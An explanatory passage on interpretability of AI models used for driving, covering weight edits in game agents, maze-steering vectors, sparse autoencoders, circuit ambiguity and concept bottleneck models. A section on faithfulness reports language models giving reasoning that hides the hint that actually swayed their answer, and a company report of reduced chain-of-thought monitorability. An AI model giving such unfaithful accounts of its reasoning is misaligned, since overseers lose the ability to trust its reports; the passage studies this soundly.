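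To check these names, they edited the weights by hand so that the agent would no longer respond to a particular feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
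| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, so the features mattered to the agent's behaviour and their names were roughly right. But the edited agent still avoided buzzsaws much better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible. Hilton and colleagues could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities, and they conclude that the network has other ways of detecting them. A similar edit to a car's network might remove one colour detector and leave another in place.

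The coin feature raised the agent's estimate of success, but this does not show that the agent was pursuing the coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a feature that responds to coins also signals that the end is near. The edits covered only hazards, so they did not test whether the coin determined where the agent went. When Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, they found that it mostly did not. The feature also seems to have responded to more than coins. In the earlier study, the estimate briefly rose from 95% to 98% by mistake when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall.

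Hilton and colleagues also found that features became easier to interpret when the training levels were more varied. On average, two researchers judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Their judgements were subjective and sometimes differed widely, and Hilton and colleagues call the general hypothesis that varied training produces interpretable features highly unproven. If it holds for driving, footage in which colour and position never vary separately is unlikely to produce an interpretable feature for either.

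### Steering an agent through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the goal of one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents. Throughout training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverged. A formula that used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent therefore had no single goal. Whether it went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze, and being close to the cheese made it more likely to go there.

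About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 whose activations were high at the location of the cheese. This alone shows that the layer contains the cheese's location, but not that the agent uses it, so they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the decisive square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

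The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese that the researchers did not identify.

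Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between an agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also built a vector for the top right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. If colour and position behaved similarly in a car's network, an engineer who tried only one direction could wrongly conclude that a cue had no influence.

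The maze agent gives us reason not to expect the imaginary car to follow one of four neat rules. Its network could contain mechanisms for both colour and position and rely on whichever is stronger in a given scene. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study of an agent that collects keys in a fixed order, names replication in other games and network designs as the most important next step.

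### Sparse autoencoders

Mini and colleagues found their channels by eye, which was possible because the cheese showed up as a bright spot on a map. In many networks, superposition mixes several features in each unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It receives a layer's activations x and computes

z = ReLU(TopK(Wₑx)), x̂ = W_d z

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Each number in z is a candidate feature. Because only a few can be active at once, researchers hope each one will stand for something recognisable. They name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

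This pressure towards few active features could make it hard for an autoencoder to separate the traffic light's two cues. Suppose a network has separate directions for "red" and "top". Both are active at every ordinary red light, so the autoencoder would probably merge them into a single feature that represents their sum, which frees another feature for the rest of the scene. To separate the cues, the autoencoder, like a probe, would need training images in which they occur separately.

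Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the driving planner whose input images they had edited. Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the route instruction (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. In a more useful test, they varied the camera image, the instruction and the car's recent motion separately. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the car's recent motion.

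In one scene, editing the traffic lights from green to red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. If the image editor put the red lamp in its usual place, both colour and position changed, and the features could have responded to either.

Gagvani and colleagues then increased individual features by hand and measured how much the planner braked. If the features that respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians are the ones that make the car stop, a feature's response to the edit should agree with its effect on braking. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't have a clear effect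 on braking. A feature labelled "red light" could therefore be active at every red light and still have little effect on whether the car stops.

Using the features to help the planner choose among its proposed paths reduced its error by 3.44%. The same correction based on the raw activations achieved 80% of that improvement. The autoencoder made the information somewhat easier to use, but most of the benefit did not depend on it.

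Researchers have tried similar methods on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of two models that control such robots, one in simulation and one on a physical arm, and changed their behaviour without retraining them. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses its features in advance, so it can check them against known values instead of naming them afterwards. This approach would suit engineers who already know they want to examine colour and position. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes several more studies of this kind, including one that used sparse autoencoders to distinguish reusable movements from memorised episodes.

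### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to follow the calculation from input to output, including how one feature leads to another, which a list of features doesn't show. Researchers first replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of sparse features. For one input, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the strongest contributions as a graph. They then suppress or strengthen some features in the original network to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

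In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, used this method on their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, for example, that it selected candidate rhyme words before starting a line of rhyming poetry. But they also concluded that describing the model faithfully would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph. The substitute never reproduces the original activations exactly, and the graph includes the difference as an unlabeled error term. If much of an output passes through these terms, the graph leaves much of it unexplained.

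A graph also describes only one input. For the car, a graph of one stop might lead from a feature for the red lamp, through a feature for "signal says stop", to the brakes. The engineers would still have to trace the inputs where the lamp's color and position conflict.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One had two yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and had learned to answer "yes" when exactly one input was "yes". If the inputs were "red" and "top", this network would detect conflict inputs. A network could compute this as "red or top, but not both", or as "red without top, or top without red". The two descriptions reach the same answers through different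 intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret its units as logical steps that fitted the activations. They also worked in reverse, starting with a possible algorithm and looking for units that respond to interventions as its steps would. They tested only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

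As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the ambiguity. Selecting only the simplest interpretations still left more than one.

These networks are far smaller than a driving network, so the result may not apply to one. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

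A related problem arises in the traffic-light example, because researchers judge a circuit by how often its output matches the full network's on some set of inputs. Suppose a car's network follows the either-cue rule. If engineers remove everything that carries colour, the remaining circuit stops the car whenever the top lamp is lit. If they instead remove everything that carries position, the remaining circuit stops the car whenever the lit lamp is red. Both circuits always match the full network on ordinary footage, even though neither follows the either-cue rule.

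Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as people can use it to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe this view and illustrate it with a recent dispute. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, leading to an explanation that misrepresents how the network works. This is similar to the position-rule car above, where copying one number created a state that no lamp produces. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

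The reply works for the driving engineers if the predictions include inputs where colour and position conflict. Both circuits cut from the either-cue car would then fail, because the position circuit goes at a red lamp at the bottom and the colour circuit goes at a green lamp on top, while the full car stops at both. Two circuits that gave the car's actual answer for all four combinations of colour and position would predict its behaviour in Syracuse equally well. The engineers would need to choose between them only if they wanted to repair the car by editing its weights, because the choice would determine which units they edited.

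## What the model's stated reasons show, and models built to use named concepts

Finding a cue inside a network takes a lot of work and access to its activations. Some driving models answer questions about a scene in words, which are much easier to read than activations. A typical answer is that the car stopped because the light is red. This answer mentions colour and not position, but it settles the engineers' question only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the decision.

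### How a driving model learns to give reasons

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *RoboTron-Drive*, describe a model of this kind. An image encoder turns camera pictures or video into lists of numbers, and a small network converts these into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then writes an answer one word at a time. If the words are y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

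p(y₁ | images, question) × p(y₂ | images, question, y₁) × …

Training adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training data more probable. The last stage used about 1.5 million driving samples from six datasets. Huang and colleagues had another language model reword some of the questions and answers for variety.

Some driving datasets contain explanations as well as answers. BDD-X, for example, has more than 77 hours of driving in 6,970 videos. Each video contains three or four actions on average, and each action has a description and a reason. A person who watches a car stop at an ordinary traffic signal will write that the light is red, and hardly anyone would write that the top lamp is lit. A model trained on these explanations therefore learns to write "red" at every such stop.

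The word "red" could itself depend on the lamp's position, since position predicts the word as well as it predicts the stop. The calculation that produces the sentence may also differ from the one that sets the brakes. At a green lamp on top, this gives four possible cars:

| Brakes depend on | Sentence depends on | The car | The sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | goes | "The light is green." |
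| Colour | Position | goes | "The light is red." |
| Position | Colour | stops | "The light is green." |
| Position | Position | stops | "The light is red." |

At an ordinary red light, all four cars stop and write that the light is red. In Syracuse, the car in the last row would be the most misleading, because its action and what it writes match but are both wrong.

If the model writes its reason after the decision, the decision can also influence what it writes. "Stopped" and "the light is red" often occur together in the training text, so the model may write "red" partly because the car has stopped.

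### Contradictory accounts of one scene

The supplement to *RoboTron-Drive* shows how much a model's stated reasons depend on its training data. Huang and colleagues asked several models to describe what the car in a BDD-X video was doing and why. RoboTron-Drive answered that the car was stationary because the traffic light was red. The other models had each been trained on only one of the six driving datasets. Two of them also described a stop at a red light, and one placed the light in the upper left corner of the picture. A model trained on the LingoQA dataset wrote that the car was accelerating because the light was green and the zebra crossing was clear. Another, trained on a dataset about road layout, listed the lanes instead of answering the question.

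In a second video, one model described a car waiting at a red light, and another described a car driving on under a green light. RoboTron-Drive wrote that the car was accelerating because of a gap in the traffic, and did not mention a light. The supplement doesn't give the right answer for either video. Unless the models were describing different moments, some of them must have been wrong.

However, these models were watching a recording of a human driver, so their explanations were guesses about someone else's reasons and cannot show whether a model explains its own decisions faithfully. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the guesses by comparing them with the reasons in the dataset. RoboTron-Drive scored 43.10, and the models trained on single datasets scored between 10.01 and 39.67. A model scores well by giving the reason a person would give, which would be the wrong reason for a car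 that brakes for the top lamp. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model to plan the car's path, but they did not test whether its explanations matched the causes of its plans.

### Tests of faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what determined an answer without relying on the model's own account. One way is to add a cue to the question. If the answer changes, the cue affected it, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

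Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with early chatbots in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they put example questions before the real one and ordered the options so that the right answer to every example was "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for the real question too, and their plausible arguments for it almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

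Later models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought contained an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

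A newer model's reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports reduced monitorability of the model's chain of thought, meaning that people or programs reading it are less able to tell what the model is doing.

The same kind of test would work on a driving model that gives reasons. The car might go at an ordinary green light but stop when the engineers moved the green lamp to the top. If the model's reason for stopping did not mention the lamp's position, the reason would be unfaithful. But the engineers would learn from the stop itself that the car uses position, whatever reason the model gave.

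*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,650 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. The questions covered three levels: objects, such as which one matters most for the decision; the scene, such as the weather or roadworks; and the decision itself. Each model wrote its reasoning before choosing an answer. GPT-4.1 had the best average score but chose the best action for the car in only 56.95% of cases.

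If these models based their decisions on what they recognised, good answers about objects should go along with good decisions. Within each model, however, most correlations between scores on different tasks were between −0.2 and 0.2, and the link between recognising objects and deciding well was only mildly positive. The larger of two Qwen models scored somewhat more consistently than the smaller one, but its correlations were still weak.

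Tang and colleagues also collected 60 pairs of scenes that look almost the same. If a model is right about 60% of single images and its successes are independent, it should be right about both images in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. When the two images call for different actions, a model that responds only to what they share gives the same answer to both, so it can't get both right. Almost all the models got both images right less often than independence would predict, which suggests that irrelevant shared features influenced their decisions. With only 60 pairs, though, the gap was statistically clear for just a few models, including small versions of Llama and Llava.

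These results give reason to doubt that the stated observations led to the decisions, but they do not directly measure whether they did. Tang and colleagues compared the written reasoning with the picture and the right answer, then sorted the mistakes into nine types, such as faulty logic, overlooked details like turn signals, and invented objects. A sentence can pass this comparison and still have had no effect on the choice that followed.

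### What written reasons are good for

A stated reason can still reveal a mistake. If a car drives through a red light and its stated reason is that the light is green, engineers have grounds to suspect its perception before its braking. The explanation might be wrong about the cause, but engineers can test it, which takes much less work than searching through the activations. Tang and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion weights to label the errors automatically, so engineers can sort far more reasoning than people could read.

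The engineers could also search the stated reasons from thousands of stops for unusual ones, as they could with occlusion scores. This search can miss a cue that never appears in the sentences. A model trained on ordinary explanations is unlikely to produce sentences about the top lamp, so their absence is very weak evidence that the lamp's position doesn't affect the car's decisions.

Written reasoning is better evidence if the model needs it to reach the decision. When a model plans a long route through roadworks, it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later. The engineers can check this by changing a sentence and letting the model continue, much as researchers edit the scene descriptions that some planners receive. If they change "the light is red" to "the light is green" and the car then goes, the words affected the decision. They still would not know whether the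 model had written "red" because of the lamp's colour or its position. Stopping at a light is also simple enough that a network can do it in one pass through its layers, without writing anything first.

### Sending the decision through named concepts

Engineers can also design a network that must base its decision on named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, an online tutorial by the developers of a software library for such networks, gives the example of a driver who has a green light while an ambulance is crossing. An ordinary network maps the pixels directly to "cross" or "stop". In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder first estimates from the pixels whether the light is green and whether an ambulance is present. A task predictor then chooses the action from these estimates alone.

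If X is the image, C the concepts and Y the action, the model computes

p(Y | X) = Σ p(Y | C) × p(C | X)

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. Take a car with the single concept "red light". The task predictor stops with a probability of 1 if the light is red and 0.05 if it isn't. The encoder mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light and gives "red light" a probability of 0.9. The car's probability of stopping is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. An engineer who notices the mistake can overwrite 0.9 with 0, and the probability of stopping drops to 0.05. In an ordinary network, there would be no such number to correct.

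The task predictor is also easy to check. The tutorial's practice example has four yes-or-no concepts, so if their values are exactly 0 or 1, the predictor can receive only 16 combinations, and the engineers can try them all.

Training requires images labelled with the concepts as well as the right action, and this labelling takes time. The bottleneck can also make the model less accurate because, like a modular system, it discards everything that isn't on the list of concepts.

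Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in a 2020 paper, "Concept Bottleneck Models", and measured how much accuracy it loses on photographs of 200 bird species. Their concepts were 112 visible traits, such as wing colour. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. A bottleneck model identified 80.1% when its two parts were trained together and 76.0% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, with concepts that doctors use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well the listed concepts cover what the task needs.

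### A concept network in a working car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, applied this idea to a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which *Nature* published in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, is a module in the middle of an existing driving planner. It translates the planner's internal numbers into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net learned these concepts from 130 million labelled scenes, and the last part of the planner has to use them to choose the car's path.

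In the 2024 version of the paper, the effect on the driving measures was less than 1%. CW-Net detected 77% of the cases where a labelled concept was present, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives the company's account. Tomov is also one of the paper's authors. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. If the planner braked because of that concept, the display correctly showed the reason for the decision, even though the concept did not match the road, and knowing this helped the researchers predict the next stop.

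In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it wasn't. An emergency braking system, separate from the planner, had stopped the car. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist properly but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on this. Both report that the driver became better at anticipating what the car would do, and MIT News reports the same of non-experts in a larger simulation study.

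Tomov argues that the explanations are causally faithful, because a concept must have triggered any braking. But in his own cyclist example, the backup system braked without going through the concepts, so his claim holds only for decisions that pass through the bottleneck. It also depends on which version of the network is running. For a case with parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used a variant whose concepts do not drive the decision, so the concepts it displays are closer to a probe's reading than to causes of the decision.

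The predictions of the drivers and the simulation volunteers are evidence that a display can be useful without this guarantee. It can help people anticipate the next stop even if it only correlates with the car's behaviour. But to repair the planner, engineers need to know that the displayed concept causes the stop.

### When the "red light" detector detects the top lamp

The engineers could not use CW-Net to find out whether a car responds to a lamp's colour or its position. CW-Net's list of concepts includes "close to a traffic light" but nothing about the lamp's colour, and its input is a symbolic description of the scene from a separate perception module. If that module mistook the top lamp for the red one, the mistake would happen before CW-Net received the description.

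Suppose the engineers instead build a concept bottleneck that starts from pixels and includes the concept "red light". The concept encoder learns from labels that people give the ordinary footage. It can fit these labels with any of the four rules, just as the original network could fit the driver's actions. If the encoder learns the position rule and the task predictor stops the car whenever the encoder outputs "red light", the car stops when a green lamp is lit in the top position, and the dashboard shows "red light".

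The design links the car's action to a concept, but it leaves unclear why the network assigned that concept. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, CW-Net cannot explain this. Overwriting the concept doesn't explain it either. If the engineers set "red light" to 0 and the car goes, they have shown only that the concept controls the brakes, which is true by design.

Adding a second concept, "top lamp lit", would not help if the engineers used only ordinary footage. The encoder could learn the same detector twice, as with the two probes, and the task predictor could divide its weight between the two concepts in any proportion, as in the two-weight model.

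In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used attribution methods to test whether concept detectors respond to what their names suggest. They found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence has the weaknesses of attribution maps, but it is consistent with the concern that a detector may not respond to what its label names.

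Koh and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained models on pictures of birds whose backgrounds were correlated with their species, then changed the backgrounds. The bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. Each trait occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to "black wings" even if it is a good guide to the species. A concept can break a misleading link in this way if it occurs in varied surroundings, but red lights do not vary in position.

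The design does make the problem easier to fix. The engineers can train the concept encoder on labelled pictures of lamps, without recordings of people driving. They can photograph a signal with rewired lamps in a car park, add horizontal signals from Texas, and label them all by colour. They can also test the encoder by itself, and someone in Syracuse would notice at once if the display showed "red light" beneath a green lamp.

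### Concept leakage

The encoder can also pass on information not covered by the concept's name, which researchers call leakage. This is possible because concept values are usually probabilities between 0 and 1, and each can carry more information than a yes or no.

Suppose the light is green, so the right label for "red light" is 0. The encoder outputs 0.02 if the car ahead is moving and 0.08 if it is braking. Both values round to "no red light", so the dashboard shows the same thing in both cases. The task predictor can still learn to stop whenever the value is above 0.05. The car would then brake in response to the car ahead, using a concept that is supposed to represent the traffic light.

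The tutorial describes three ways to train the two parts, which differ in how much they encourage this. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time. The usual penalty for a concept with label 0 is −ln(1 − c), where c is the output. If the encoder raises its output from 0.02 to 0.08 to signal that the car ahead is braking, the penalty rises only from about 0.02 to 0.08. Joint training favours this if it reduces the driving error by more than the added 0.06. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first and then stays fixed, so it isn't rewarded for adding a signal. But brake lights look somewhat like a red traffic light and might raise its output anyway, and the task predictor can learn to use the difference. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true labels, which are only 0 or 1, so it cannot learn what 0.08 means.

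Leakage can make a correct intervention dangerous. An engineer who sees that the light is green might replace 0.08 with exactly 0. This is the right value for "red light", but the change erases the information about the car ahead, and the imaginary car drives into the car ahead.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concepts carry information beyond what their names describe, and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove it. This leakage may explain some of the advantage of joint training in the bird experiment, although a predictor trained on the encoder's real outputs can also learn to allow for the encoder's mistakes.

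Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop the signal in the example, but the car would lose information it needs about the car ahead, which nothing on its list represents. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez use rounded concepts and add a separate channel for information that the list leaves out. They also let the prediction of one concept depend on the values of others, since concepts often occur together. The separate channel explicitly carries the unnamed part of the decision, and position could pass through it. If the list contained both "top lamp lit" and "red light", the model could use the link between them to infer the second from the first.

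Rounded concepts can still carry hidden information if they are often wrong, because the mistakes may follow a pattern that the task predictor can use. This could happen in CW-Net, whose precision is 23%, though that figure alone does not show that it does. Comparing the concepts with careful labels can expose such mistakes.
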